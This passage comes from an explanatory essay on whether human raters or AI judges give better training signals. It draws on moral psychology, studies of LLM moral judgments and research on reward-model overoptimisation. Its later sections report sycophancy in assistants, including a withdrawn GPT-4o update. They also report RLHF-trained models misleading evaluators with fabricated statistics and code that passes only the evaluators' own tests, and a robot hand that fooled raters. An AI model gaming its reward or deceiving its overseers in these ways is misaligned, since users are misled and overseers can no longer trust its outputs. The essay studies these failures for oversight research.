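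The researchers asked 11 models to predict these judgments. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at choosing which of two replies the participant had preferred, with 64.6 per cent correct, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Five of the models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants. Opus 4.7 was the worst, however, at answering yes-or-no questions about what participants wanted the model to do, with 76.7 per cent correct. Mistral Large was the best at those, with 82.7 per cent, but barely beat guessing when choosing between replies. A developer who chose the top model on either task as an AI judge would therefore get one that did poorly on the other.

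Three people tried the same task on seven of the conversations. They chose the preferred reply 50, 63 and 72 per cent of the time, while the models averaged 54 per cent on those conversations. The best person also beat the average score of the top model for each conversation, which was 66.5 per cent, while the worst did no better than chance. On the yes-or-no questions, people and models did about equally well. Pairs of human annotators agreed on the preferred reply only 58 per cent of the time on average.

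This evidence only weakly supports the reply. Some people may be better than current AI judges at predicting how someone will receive an answer, but three annotators and seven conversations are too few to establish it, and developers have since released stronger models. Also, one of the three replies in the task was always the participant's own, and participants may have liked it for reasons no outsider could see.

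The results suggest that a human rater might be worth having for users who report a mental health diagnosis. The models were considerably worse at tracking these participants' emotions, scoring 0.20 compared with 0.31 for the others on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Mistakes about these users could also do the most damage. But the human pilot included very few of them, so nobody knows yet whether a stranger would read them any better. Li and colleagues' results give reason to doubt it, although they also suggest choosing raters who resemble the users.

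AI judges can often predict hurt feelings too, as GPT-4 did for Jill and her curtains. Only the person who received the answer has special knowledge of how it felt. This is a reason to collect ratings from users themselves, but not to trust a hired rater over a model.

Users' own reports can be unreliable too. One of Lubrano and colleagues' three annotators had also been the participant in one of the seven conversations. When asked again weeks later, this person repeated only 60 per cent of their earlier choices between replies. A user who has just read a flattering answer can report that it felt good, but not yet whether it led to a bad decision.

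## Whose moral judgment should count in unfamiliar cases?

Raters sometimes have to judge harm to people who take no part in the conversation. Suppose an AI agent that manages a shipping company's fleet proposes burning a cheaper, dirtier fuel along a distant coast, and a rater has to approve or reject the plan (the details and numbers are invented). The savings would keep 40 jobs at a depot in the rater's town. The smoke would raise the risk of dying that year by one in two million for each of the coast's ten million residents. That means five deaths on average, but nobody would ever find out which people the smoke had killed.

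A simulator can show whether a ball passes through a wall, but nothing comparable can show which moral judgment is right in an unfamiliar case. Any evidence that people judge such cases better than models do has to come from another source. Several philosophers think evolution gives a reason to expect the opposite.

### Why moral intuitions might fail in new situations

In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer discusses two thought experiments about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other, the only way to stop it is to push a very large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people would flip the switch but wouldn't push the stranger, although both actions kill one person to save five.

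Singer's explanation is that for most of our evolutionary history people could hurt each other only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we developed a strong emotional response to that kind of violence. Killing by flipping a switch became possible only in the past century or two, too recently to have shaped our inherited responses. He thinks it doesn't matter morally how long ago a way of killing became possible, so we should give the difference in feeling no weight.

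The fuel plan resembles ancestral violence even less than the switch does, because it has no attacker and no identifiable victim. Singer also argues that evolution favoured concern for relatives and for people who return favours, but not for strangers in general. If he is right, a rater may feel very little about the five deaths and a good deal about 40 neighbours losing their jobs.

Asking raters for their reasons may not expose the problem. Singer describes a study in which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt told people about a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two forms of contraception and are glad they did it. Most people immediately said it was wrong. They mentioned inbreeding or emotional harm, remembered that the story ruled these out, and kept to their verdict anyway. A developer who collected written explanations from such people would learn how they defended the verdict,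 but not what had produced it.

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues more generally against moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, even after reflection. She starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, people nearly everywhere think that they owe more to their own children than to strangers and that they should repay kindness. Realists then have to explain how selection relates to the moral truths they believe in.

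One option is that natural selection shaped our moral judgments with no relation to independent moral truths. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, in which case we would arrive only by luck. The other option is that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise moral truths. Street thinks a simpler explanation is that parents who felt they had to protect their children left more descendants, whether or not the feeling matched any independent truth.

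Accurate physical intuitions helped our ancestors survive, since someone who misjudges where a rock will land may get hit. A moral feeling could have helped them just by making them act in a useful way, whether or not it was correct. The case for trusting evolved expectations about objects therefore doesn't automatically extend to morals.

Street also doubts that careful thought can fix the problem for a realist. To test one value judgment, we have to rely on others, and selection has influenced those too. The same applies to an AI judge if it learned its values from human writing. A model can reason about the fuel plan much longer than a rater, but its reasoning still has to start from some judgment about what matters.

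Street calls her evolutionary premises speculative, and the weak evidence for inborn moral preferences in infants is a reason for caution. But her argument requires only that selection influenced broad tendencies, such as favouring one's own family. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) defends the second option against the three main objections. If that defence succeeds, some evolved attitudes may reflect moral truths, but a developer would still need to know which ones.

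### What an intuition needs in order to work

Joshua Greene, whose brain-imaging research Singer relied on, applies the argument to unfamiliar cases in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014). He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. He argues that our automatic responses work well only when trial and error has shaped them. This can happen through evolution, as with a fear of snakes, through culture, as when people fear guns though no gun has ever harmed them, or through personal experience, as when someone who has been burned learns to avoid a hot stove.

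Greene calls a problem unfamiliar when none of these sources has given us adequate experience of it. His examples include climate change and global poverty. *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?* (Lott, 2016) quotes his conclusion that it would be "a cognitive miracle" if our moral instincts about such problems were reliably good. Greene recommends relying more on conscious reasoning in these cases.

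In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), Greene requires experience of similar cases and good feedback, much as Kahneman and Klein do, but adds that the feedback has to reflect what people actually value. Greene illustrates one way learning can go wrong with the example of rats trained to press a lever for food. Under some conditions, a rat that has eaten until it is full still presses the lever, because training has attached a value to pressing it that doesn't change when the rat no longer wants the food.

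Decisions like the fuel plan provide neither good cases nor good feedback. The people who burn the fuel never learn who died, but they do hear from their employers and neighbours, who benefit from the fuel.

Greene argues that these limits apply to any decision-maker that assigns values directly to actions based on past rewards, however sophisticated its learning. A reward model could have the same problem. If its raters routinely approve plans that harm distant people, it will learn to give such plans high scores.

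The aversion to pushing the stranger may not be a specifically evolved response. Greene earlier suggested that it was inborn, but by 2017 he thought it was mainly learned. He doesn't think this makes the aversion more trustworthy, since learning from the wrong cases can mislead people just as an outdated instinct can.

### Does the argument assume a moral view?

Berker (2009) argues in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that facts about the brain and its history can't show which intuitions are mistaken. Greene and Singer wanted to discredit "deontological" intuitions (about duties and rights) while keeping "consequentialist" ones (about outcomes). But the judgment that five deaths are worse than one also comes from an evolved brain, as do our judgments about mathematics. If an evolutionary origin were enough to discredit an intuition, it would discredit these too.

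Singer tried to answer this in advance by suggesting that the judgment about five deaths is a "rational intuition" rather than a product of our evolutionary past, because natural selection would not have favored caring equally about everyone. Berker finds that hard to believe. Singer has a point, since impartial concern for ten million strangers would hardly have helped our ancestors. But people might have become impartial by extending an evolved concern for their own group, in which case the judgment has the same origin as the intuitions Singer rejects.

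Berker also objects to treating moral emotions as unreliable shortcuts. Psychologists can calculate the right answer to a statistical problem, so they can show that a shortcut for solving it is unreliable. Nobody can show that an emotional response to the footbridge case is unreliable without first deciding what the right answer is.

Berker thinks Greene and Singer have a better argument, which is that some intuitions respond to morally irrelevant things, such as whether a killing happens at close range. But calling them irrelevant is itself a moral judgment, and once we accept it, the brain scans add nothing to the argument.

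Judgment of the fuel plan depends heavily on a moral premise that evolutionary history can't settle. Most raters would probably agree that a death on another continent matters as much as one nearby. But to reject the plan because of its total harm, they also have to accept that tiny risks to ten million people together outweigh the loss of 40 jobs. A critic could reply that no resident faces a risk large enough to complain about, and that adding up the risks ignores that each person has a separate life.

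The science behind the argument is also disputed. Greene and colleagues had sorted dilemmas by whether the person acting causes serious bodily harm to a particular victim, and expected this to separate the cases that prompt deontological judgments from the rest. Berker gives a counterexample from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley, and pushing the turntable would save them but crush a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing is permissible, even though the harm is direct. When five moral philosophers examined the "personal" dilemmas from the original study, a majority thought only five of the 19 involved a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option. Greene has admitted that his way of sorting the dilemmas "does not work".

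Singer had also cited Greene's finding that people who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome an emotion. Berker reports that a later analysis of the same data contradicted this. In notes he described as work in progress, Greene defended his statistical test as standard but granted that Berker had a valid point about the analysis. Dale and Gawronski write in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists now reject Greene's two-system theory on empirical grounds. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that slow, careful raters will favour good outcomes and that quick, emotional ones will favour rules.

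### Testing raters by their own standards

Lott makes an objection similar to Berker's. Many people think it is worse to use someone's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. The stranger's death on the footbridge is a means, while the deaths from the smoke would be a side effect. The philosopher Warren Quinn defended this distinction by appealing to an ideal in which people are equals and nobody may force them to serve other people's plans. Lott argues that if a defence like this succeeds, the intuition's origin doesn't matter, and that if none succeeds, we should doubt the intuition whatever its origin.

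But Lott accepts that research can show when people's judgments depend on something they themselves consider irrelevant. One of Greene's examples is juries in death-penalty cases. If research shows that race affects their verdicts, and race shouldn't affect them, then some of the verdicts are bad.

A developer could test raters by showing one group the fuel plan with the coast on another continent and a second group the same plan with the coast an hour's drive away. If the first group approved it more often, and raters in both groups said that distance shouldn't matter, some of them would be making a mistake by their own standards. The developer wouldn't have to decide whether small risks add up. The developer could also give an AI judge the same test.

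The test would also show whether an intuition about a new case is reliable in at least one respect, which is more useful than labelling the whole case unfamiliar. Dale (2020) argues in *Neurons and normativity* that nobody can draw a clear line between familiar and unfamiliar problems. Learning to drive is new to a teenager, but it depends on very old abilities, such as judging distance. Familiarity also differs between people. Climate change is familiar to a climate scientist's daughter but may be much less so to her friend.

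Dale concludes that we should abandon the concept. To choose raters, though, it may be enough to compare how much relevant experience people have. A doctor who treats lung disease near a port, for example, has more experience relevant to the fuel plan than most people do. However, Dale counts people as familiar with a problem if they have thought about it. By Greene's later standard, thinking about air pollution doesn't improve someone's intuitions much unless they also find out when they were wrong.

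An intuition may also work in a new case because it follows a general rule. Singer traces our sense of fairness to animals that groom each other and refuse to help those that don't return the favour. An app that secretly overcharges a million customers by one cent each is a modern invention, but most people would recognise it as cheating. The fuel plan is harder because it doesn't break any agreement with the people on the coast.

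Freiman gives a limited defence of intuition in *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, and argues that our intuitions can be a good guide to personal conduct even if outcomes are what ultimately matter. Greene also advises trusting them in everyday situations and using deliberate reasoning for controversial, large-scale problems. On this view, a rater's first reaction is better evidence about whether an assistant has broken a promise than about where ships should burn dirty fuel.

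### How closely do models match human moral judgments?

In a 2023 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rate how moral or immoral the actions were in 464 scenarios from published psychology studies. The model's ratings agreed closely with the average human ratings, with a correlation of 0.95.

That result has several limits. The scenarios were already published, so they, or discussions of them, could have been in the model's training data. Most described actions that people find fairly easy to rate. A high correlation also doesn't show that the ratings are the same. If a model rated every action exactly two points more harshly than people did, the correlation would still be perfect. And an average hides disagreement, so a model that matches it may not represent anyone's view.

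Sarah Schröder and colleagues tested in 2025 whether the agreement would hold after small changes in wording. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few letters or words in each to give it a different meaning. In one, someone cuts off a local elder's beard to shame him, which they changed to shave him. People's ratings of the original and reworded versions correlated at only 0.54, because they noticed that many of the actions were now better or worse. GPT-4's ratings hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99.

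People were right to change their ratings here, because a shave isn't a humiliation. The close agreement in the earlier study may therefore have arisen partly because its scenarios resembled text the model had learned from. A model that relies on such resemblance is a poor judge of new cases, especially when they look like old ones. For example, if one word in the fuel plan changed from "raise" to "reduce", the judge would need to reverse its verdict.

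Models have also had trouble with changes in wording that should make no difference. In a 2025 study, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma set a moral rule against a better outcome, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer harm caused by doing nothing to harm caused by acting.

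A second experiment, with 474 people, found the omission bias again. Most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, so rephrasing it could reverse their advice. A third experiment, with 491 people, found both biases in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. The researchers then compared models with and without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot, and the results suggested that this training had caused the biases.

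These biases would matter for the fuel plan. Suppose one agent switches its ships from clean fuel to dirty fuel, while another finds that its ships already burn dirty fuel and leaves them alone. Both decisions lead to the same five deaths. A judge with a strong omission bias might reject the first and approve the second. Some moral theories distinguish between acting and not acting, so these verdicts wouldn't prove the judge wrong.

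The tendency to say "no" is easier to call a mistake. Suppose the agent can only keep the clean fuel or switch to the dirty one. If a judge answers "no" to both "Should it switch?" and "Should it keep the clean fuel?", at least one answer must be wrong under any moral theory that says the agent should do one or the other.

People also judge the same case differently depending on which case they saw first. In research Lott describes, both philosophers and non-philosophers did this when judging cases like the switch and the footbridge. The philosophers were also more likely to accept a general principle about means and side effects if they had seen the switch case first. Their expertise didn't prevent the order effect, and it may have led them to build a theory on the result.

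Developers have since replaced all the models in these studies, so the results can't show how strong the biases are in current models. They do suggest two simple checks for any new AI judge. A developer can change a few letters in a case so that its meaning changes, and see whether the verdict changes too. The developer can also reverse the question without changing the choice, and see whether the verdict stays the same.

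These studies show that the people in the experiments read altered scenarios more carefully than the models did, and gave steadier answers when researchers rephrased a question. That supports using human raters to check AI judges of that generation on new cases. But none of the studies had a moral answer key independent of human opinion, and a judge could read carefully and answer steadily while being consistently wrong about distant victims. The results therefore don't show that people are better at deciding how much a tiny risk to ten million strangers matters.

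### One human prior or many?

People seem to share some moral responses. Greene notes that people from many cultures think it is worse to push the stranger than to flip the switch, usually without being able to explain the difference. In a study published in 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues put these dilemmas to 70,000 people in 42 countries. Overall, 81 per cent approved of flipping the switch and 51 per cent approved of pushing the stranger. The same pattern appeared across countries, but its strength varied considerably.

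Societies also differ in what they think makes an action wrong. In 2016 Clark Barrett and colleagues compared ten societies, including people in Los Angeles and villagers in Fiji. They found that whether someone had done harm on purpose or by accident mattered much more in some societies than in others. A rater from a society that gives intent more weight might be more willing to excuse an agent that didn't foresee the effects of the smoke.

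One theory in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* would explain why cultures agree on some moral judgments and differ on others. It compares morality to language. People are born with the ability to make moral judgments and with some limits on what those judgments can be, and each culture develops its own morality within those limits. If this is right, humans do share a prior, but it leaves many moral questions open, just as an inborn capacity for language doesn't determine whether a child will speak Finnish or Thai.

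A developer who pools ratings is therefore choosing whose values to use. Suppose 60 per cent of raters from the depot's town would approve the fuel plan, and 10 per cent of those from the coast would. If the developer recruits 90 people from the town and 10 from the coast, 55 per cent of the raters will approve. With equal numbers from each place, only 35 per cent will.

Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't avoid the choice of whose judgment should count. Mohammad Atari and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT's answers to psychological tests were most like those of people in Western, wealthy societies. The further a country was from the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the model's (r = −0.70). An AI judge's verdict can therefore reflect a particular culture even if it is the same for everyone.

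### Are people the source of human values?

Street resolves her own dilemma by giving up realism. If what is good for us depends on what we would value after reflection, then evolution helped shape the values that determine it, and there is no independent moral truth for evolution to have pushed us away from. On this view, people have authority over values, but a rater's quick judgment may still be mistaken, because the rater may approve of something they would reject after more thought.

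Sophie Bridgers, a researcher at Google DeepMind, defended a similar position in an online discussion with Charlie Steiner, who also works on AI alignment. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues had described people as "definitionally accurate" about human values. Steiner replied that this assumption is convenient for easy problems but fails for hard ones. People give different answers in different contexts. They may also disagree with their own answer when asked whether it was good, and may even prefer an AI system's answer. If people were accurate by definition, these conflicting answers would all have to be right.

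Bridgers agreed that a group of raters can be wrong about its own values if it lacks time or expertise, or has poor incentives. She meant that a value isn't a human value unless people hold it, and that an AI system's action doesn't fit human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions. She conceded that "accuracy" was a misleading word and said that people are by definition the source of information about human values.

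This clarification makes the claim hard to deny but quite weak. It rules out actions that no human would accept after careful thought. The fuel plan isn't one of these, because some thoughtful people would accept it and others wouldn't. The definition doesn't specify how many people have to approve, or which ones. It also doesn't support a hired rater's verdict over a model's, since the model might be better at predicting what people would think under good conditions.

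Bridgers proposed creating better conditions for human judgment through discussion, diverse experts and AI assistance. Steiner doubted that this would lead to a single answer. People's conclusions can depend on what they happen to have read, or on how someone frames an argument. Some people may also regard their snap judgments as an important part of being human, and wouldn't see reasoning them away as an improvement. Steiner thought researchers should look for a way to learn human values that allows for inconsistency and disagreement, rather than try to make people more accurate.

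Steiner then argued that a human committee might not need to meet. A committee is a physical system, so a good enough model could predict what it would say about a proposal and treat that prediction as feedback before making an important decision. He added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than one that exists only as a calculation inside the model.

Steiner is right that holding the meeting won't reveal anything new about the committee's verdict if the model has predicted it accurately. His argument shows that human authority doesn't always require a person to look at each decision. But his model is still predicting human verdicts, so people remain the source of the values, and the argument doesn't show that a model can do without their judgment.

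Perfect prediction also wouldn't settle the problem that Steiner himself raised. Suppose 60 per cent of a committee would approve the fuel plan if the briefing began with the jobs, but only 35 per cent if it began with the deaths. A perfect model would predict both results, but the predictions alone wouldn't determine which briefing to use, because that depends on what counts as a fair way to consult people. A method that allowed for inconsistency would need someone to choose a rule for such cases.

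### How would anyone check the prediction?

Bridgers asked how we would know that a model had learned such a method, or that its predictions were right. She argued that finding out would require some form of human input, although it needn't resemble the ratings used in training today. If the model proved accurate, people could be less involved afterwards, but they would still have to check it from time to time because values change and the system might too.

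This is a strong objection to the idea that prediction could replace people from the start. A prediction of what a committee would say is a factual claim, and the direct way to test it is to ask a committee. A developer could use records of past decisions instead, but those are also human judgments and would contain few cases like the fuel plan.

The reply doesn't show that people need to be involved often. If a committee considers 300 randomly chosen proposals and the model predicts every verdict correctly, the developer can be about 95 per cent confident that the model would mispredict the committee's verdict on no more than 1 per cent of proposals of that kind. That might be enough to let the model handle routine decisions.

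However, random sampling gives little protection against rare failures, as Christiano accepted, and unfamiliar cases may be rare. If only one proposal in 5,000 involves a tiny risk to millions of people, a sample of 300 has about a 6 per cent chance of including any. The developer would therefore have to look for such proposals and put them to the committee. This check would work even if people judge these cases badly, as Steiner could argue, because it would only measure whether the model can predict the committee's verdicts.

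Bridgers's own example of human involvement uses both human and model judgment. A group of carefully chosen people would answer and discuss questions about their values. An AI system would turn their answers into a draft constitution and show how the draft would apply to particular situations. The group would then criticise the draft, and the system could point out where their criticisms conflicted with what they had said before.

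For instance, members might say that every life counts equally and also that nobody should worry about a risk of one in two million. The system could show them that ignoring the risk would mean approving a plan that kills five people on average. They might decide that small risks matter when enough people face them, or they might keep both principles and explain why the jobs justify the deaths. This process would handle unfamiliar cases better than a quick rating because it would show people consequences they can't easily feel. But it would also let the system influence them through the examples it chose.

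Steiner also worried about manipulation, but simulating the committee inside a model would make manipulation harder for people to notice. Members of a real committee, or outsiders, could complain about a one-sided briefing. With a simulated committee, someone has to inspect the simulation to find out what the members were told. Bridgers was also reluctant to let a system overrule people who disagreed with it on the grounds that it knew their values better, although she accepted that safety might sometimes require this.

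Neither of them discussed who should be on the committee. A model's prediction of how people from the depot's town would vote on the fuel plan could be perfect and still leave out the people on the coast. Those people may know no more than anyone else about ethics or the effects of smoke, and their intuitions about tiny risks may be just as unreliable, but they have a claim to be consulted because they would breathe the smoke.

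## How does each signal fail when models change or train against it?

Most of the comparisons so far tested judges on a fixed set of cases. Optimisation pressure changes the cases, and mistakes that are rare in a test can become common in training.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one in every 1,000 answers a model writes is wrong but so persuasive that the judge gives it the top score, and that the judge scores all the others correctly. This judge is 99.9 per cent accurate on answers picked at random. If a developer generates ten answers to a question and keeps the highest-scoring one, the chance of keeping a persuasive wrong answer is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 answers the chance is about 63 per cent, and with 10,000 it is nearly 100 per cent.

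### How much optimisation can a judge take?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against these smaller models. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

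They optimised in two ways. One was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The other was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The true score followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha' - \beta' \log d)$$

$R$ is the improvement in the true score. The distance $d$ is the square root of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha'$ and $\beta'$ do the same. For best-of-$n$, $d^2 = \log n - (n-1)/n$.

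The table below uses $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, and assumes the reward model's own score rises by 1.2 per unit of distance. These three numbers are invented, but the curve has the shape that Gao and colleagues found.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Reward model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
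| 10,000 | 2.87 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at about 150 answers, and choosing from 60,000 loses a third of the improvement. A developer who saw only the reward model's score would think the 60,000-answer result was the best yet. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-$n$ formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

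Random errors alone would not usually cause the fall. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. For each point an answer gains on the reward model's score, its true score rises on average by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true score}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real, so progress is slower than it looks but doesn't reverse. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to out-of-distribution failures. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to favour length, and training against it may then produce answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

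A judge's errors can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a judge that adds the same amount to every score and still ranks all the answers correctly. Errors do damage when they favour something training can produce more of. In one of the paper's cases, a prompt change raised a score for the model's explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by getting the model to mimic the expected wording, but the model didn't become more precise at identifying defects.

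### Do more data or better methods help?

More comparisons help, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that the largest true improvement a developer can get from $M$ comparisons grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the growth were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the range tested in the paper, would increase the improvement by only about 40 per cent.

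The same trend appeared when random noise reversed 33.6 per cent of the labels, mostly in close comparisons. Random mistakes partly cancel out, because they don't consistently favour any kind of answer. If a third of the labels had been wrong because raters liked flattery, adding more labels would have trained the reward model to score flattery highly. The experiment couldn't test this, because its labels came from another reward model whose scores were treated as the truth.

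Methods that skip the separate reward model have the same problem. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), the formula that describes the decline in reinforcement learning also fits these methods surprisingly well, and correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline. Gao and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping training early. It didn't improve the true score a model could reach at a given distance from the original, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

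Developers can also collect new human comparisons during training and fit a new reward model to them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same training into $k$ rounds adds $\beta' d \log k$ to the true score. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes diminishing gains from repeated retraining. New comparisons can correct a reward model's errors in predicting what raters want, but not errors in the raters' own judgment.

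### What does human approval reward?

Gao and colleagues noted that their experiment left out the difference between what raters choose and what they actually want. The best-known result of that difference is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they would like to hear even when it is false.

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants often abandoned correct answers when a user questioned them, and they praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. In human preference data of the kind developers use for training, whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

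Later models were still sycophantic. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments, participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies higher and were more willing to use it again, so training on their ratings would encourage sycophancy.

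Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

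Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

Human judgment therefore helped cause the problem and also gave the earliest warning of it. Users rated individual replies, and people like reading replies that agree with them. The testers had formed an impression of the model as a whole. If those impressions had become the training reward, a model might have learned to satisfy the testers too.

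### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Flattery is fairly easy to recognise once someone looks for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a less visible failure, in which a model learns to make its wrong answers look right.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, too little time to read the passage carefully. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were experienced readers, and the ten for the programming task were students who knew the programming language well. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether they were judging the model from before or after training.

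Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were correct. The table shows how the evaluators' own accuracy changed. The figures for wrong answers come from questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All judgments that were mistaken, before → after |
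|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model trained on human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, with a reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

An error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two options. The evaluators were making an effort, since they used all their time on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones. But the trained model gave more consistent arguments and better-sounding evidence, some of it invented. In one case, it supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, which the evaluator cited as a reason to agree.

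Wen and colleagues trained the programming model using two simple tests as a stand-in for human approval, rather than human ratings. They chose this because they had noticed that evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple tests. After training, the model's faulty programs often passed the new tests that evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read, which made evaluators more dependent on those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

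Training also made a majority vote more likely to approve a wrong answer. If 25 evaluators judged a wrong answer independently, each with the average chance of approving it shown in the first row of the table, a majority would approve it about 18 per cent of the time before training and about 94 per cent after. Adding evaluators would have made this error less likely with the original model but more likely with the trained one.

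These were small models by current standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. But Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, and those models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less often when wrong. The flaws in the reward therefore explain the result better than any general effect of training.

### Do people check answers or defer to them?

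An obvious remedy is to give evaluators more time and let them look things up. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 106 people and 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half also got a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

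The participants with the list got 73 per cent of the questions right, and the others got 74 per cent. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer would have got 75 per cent. On average, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Some said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as evidence that it was right. Finding nothing is weak evidence when someone doesn't know where a mistake would show up. Experts thought only 39 per cent of GPT-4's suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the correct answer.

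Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could question a language model did better than either people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average compared with 5.6), and those who asked the model nothing did best. This fits a strategy of answering when you know the answer and accepting the model's answer when you don't. People who use this strategy score better, but they can't catch the model's mistakes on subjects they don't know. The pattern didn't appear in the experiment's reading task, so this explanation covers only part of the original result.

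Voudouris and colleagues list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgment that depends on context, limited attention and throughput, trouble checking work beyond one's expertise, trouble with counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened if things had been different), and disagreement about values. These experiments illustrate several of them. People show biased judgment when they rate flattery highly, and a three-minute limit makes the limits on attention and throughput worse. More time or skill wouldn't necessarily remove disagreement about values.

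*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists "idiosyncratic priors" among the sources of systematic human error. One of its open questions is whether giving more weight to confident raters would improve training. Wen and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because training a model on the reading task led more evaluators to approve its wrong answers with complete confidence. Weighting by confidence would have given those mistakes more influence.

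### Could a developer correct for what raters believe?

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a different remedy. It starts from a 2017 example in which people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by judging videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but seemed, from the camera's angle, to be holding it, and raters approved. People are generally much better than models at judging depth and contact in everyday scenes, but training still produced a hand position that fooled them.

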